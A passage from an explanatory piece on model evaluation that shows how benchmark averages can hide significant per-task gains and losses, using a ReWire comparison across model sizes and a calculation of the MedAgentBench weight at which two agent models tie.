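| SocialIQA | −1.02 | 1.6 | +0.33 |
| PIQA | −3.01 | 1.5 | +0.53 |
| HellaSwag | −6.34 | 0.7 | +0.86 |
| *Mean* | +0.21 | | |

After correction for 11 tests, ReWire's gain on MMLU and its loss on HellaSwag are both significant, and the loss is three times as large. Its average is still 0.21 points higher than the other model's, and a reader who saw only the averages would reasonably conclude that rewriting makes no difference. Which model has the higher average depends on ARC, and without SciQ the two tie exactly.

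ReWire's lead in the mean score was 0.63 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.16 at 1.5 billion and 0.21 at 7 billion. At the same sizes, it trailed on HellaSwag by 0.7, 2.4 and 6.3 points. A team that tested only the smallest model would have seen a small average gain and no clear drawback. The largest model also trained on more tokens, so training length may account for some of the widening gap on HellaSwag.

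Finally, a team can publish the weight at which its recommendation would change, using the same algebra as for two benchmarks. In the comparison of agents, OpenThinkerAgent-32B leads Nemotron-Terminal-32B by an average of 7.0 points on the six benchmarks other than MedAgentBench and trails it by 14.8 points on MedAgentBench. The two models tie when MedAgentBench gets 7.0 / (7.0 + 14.8) = 32% of the weight and the other six share the rest equally. The published average gives MedAgentBench 14%. A company building a coding assistant can follow the published ranking, but a hospital that would put a third or more of the weight on medical records would do better with Nemotron-Terminal-32B.
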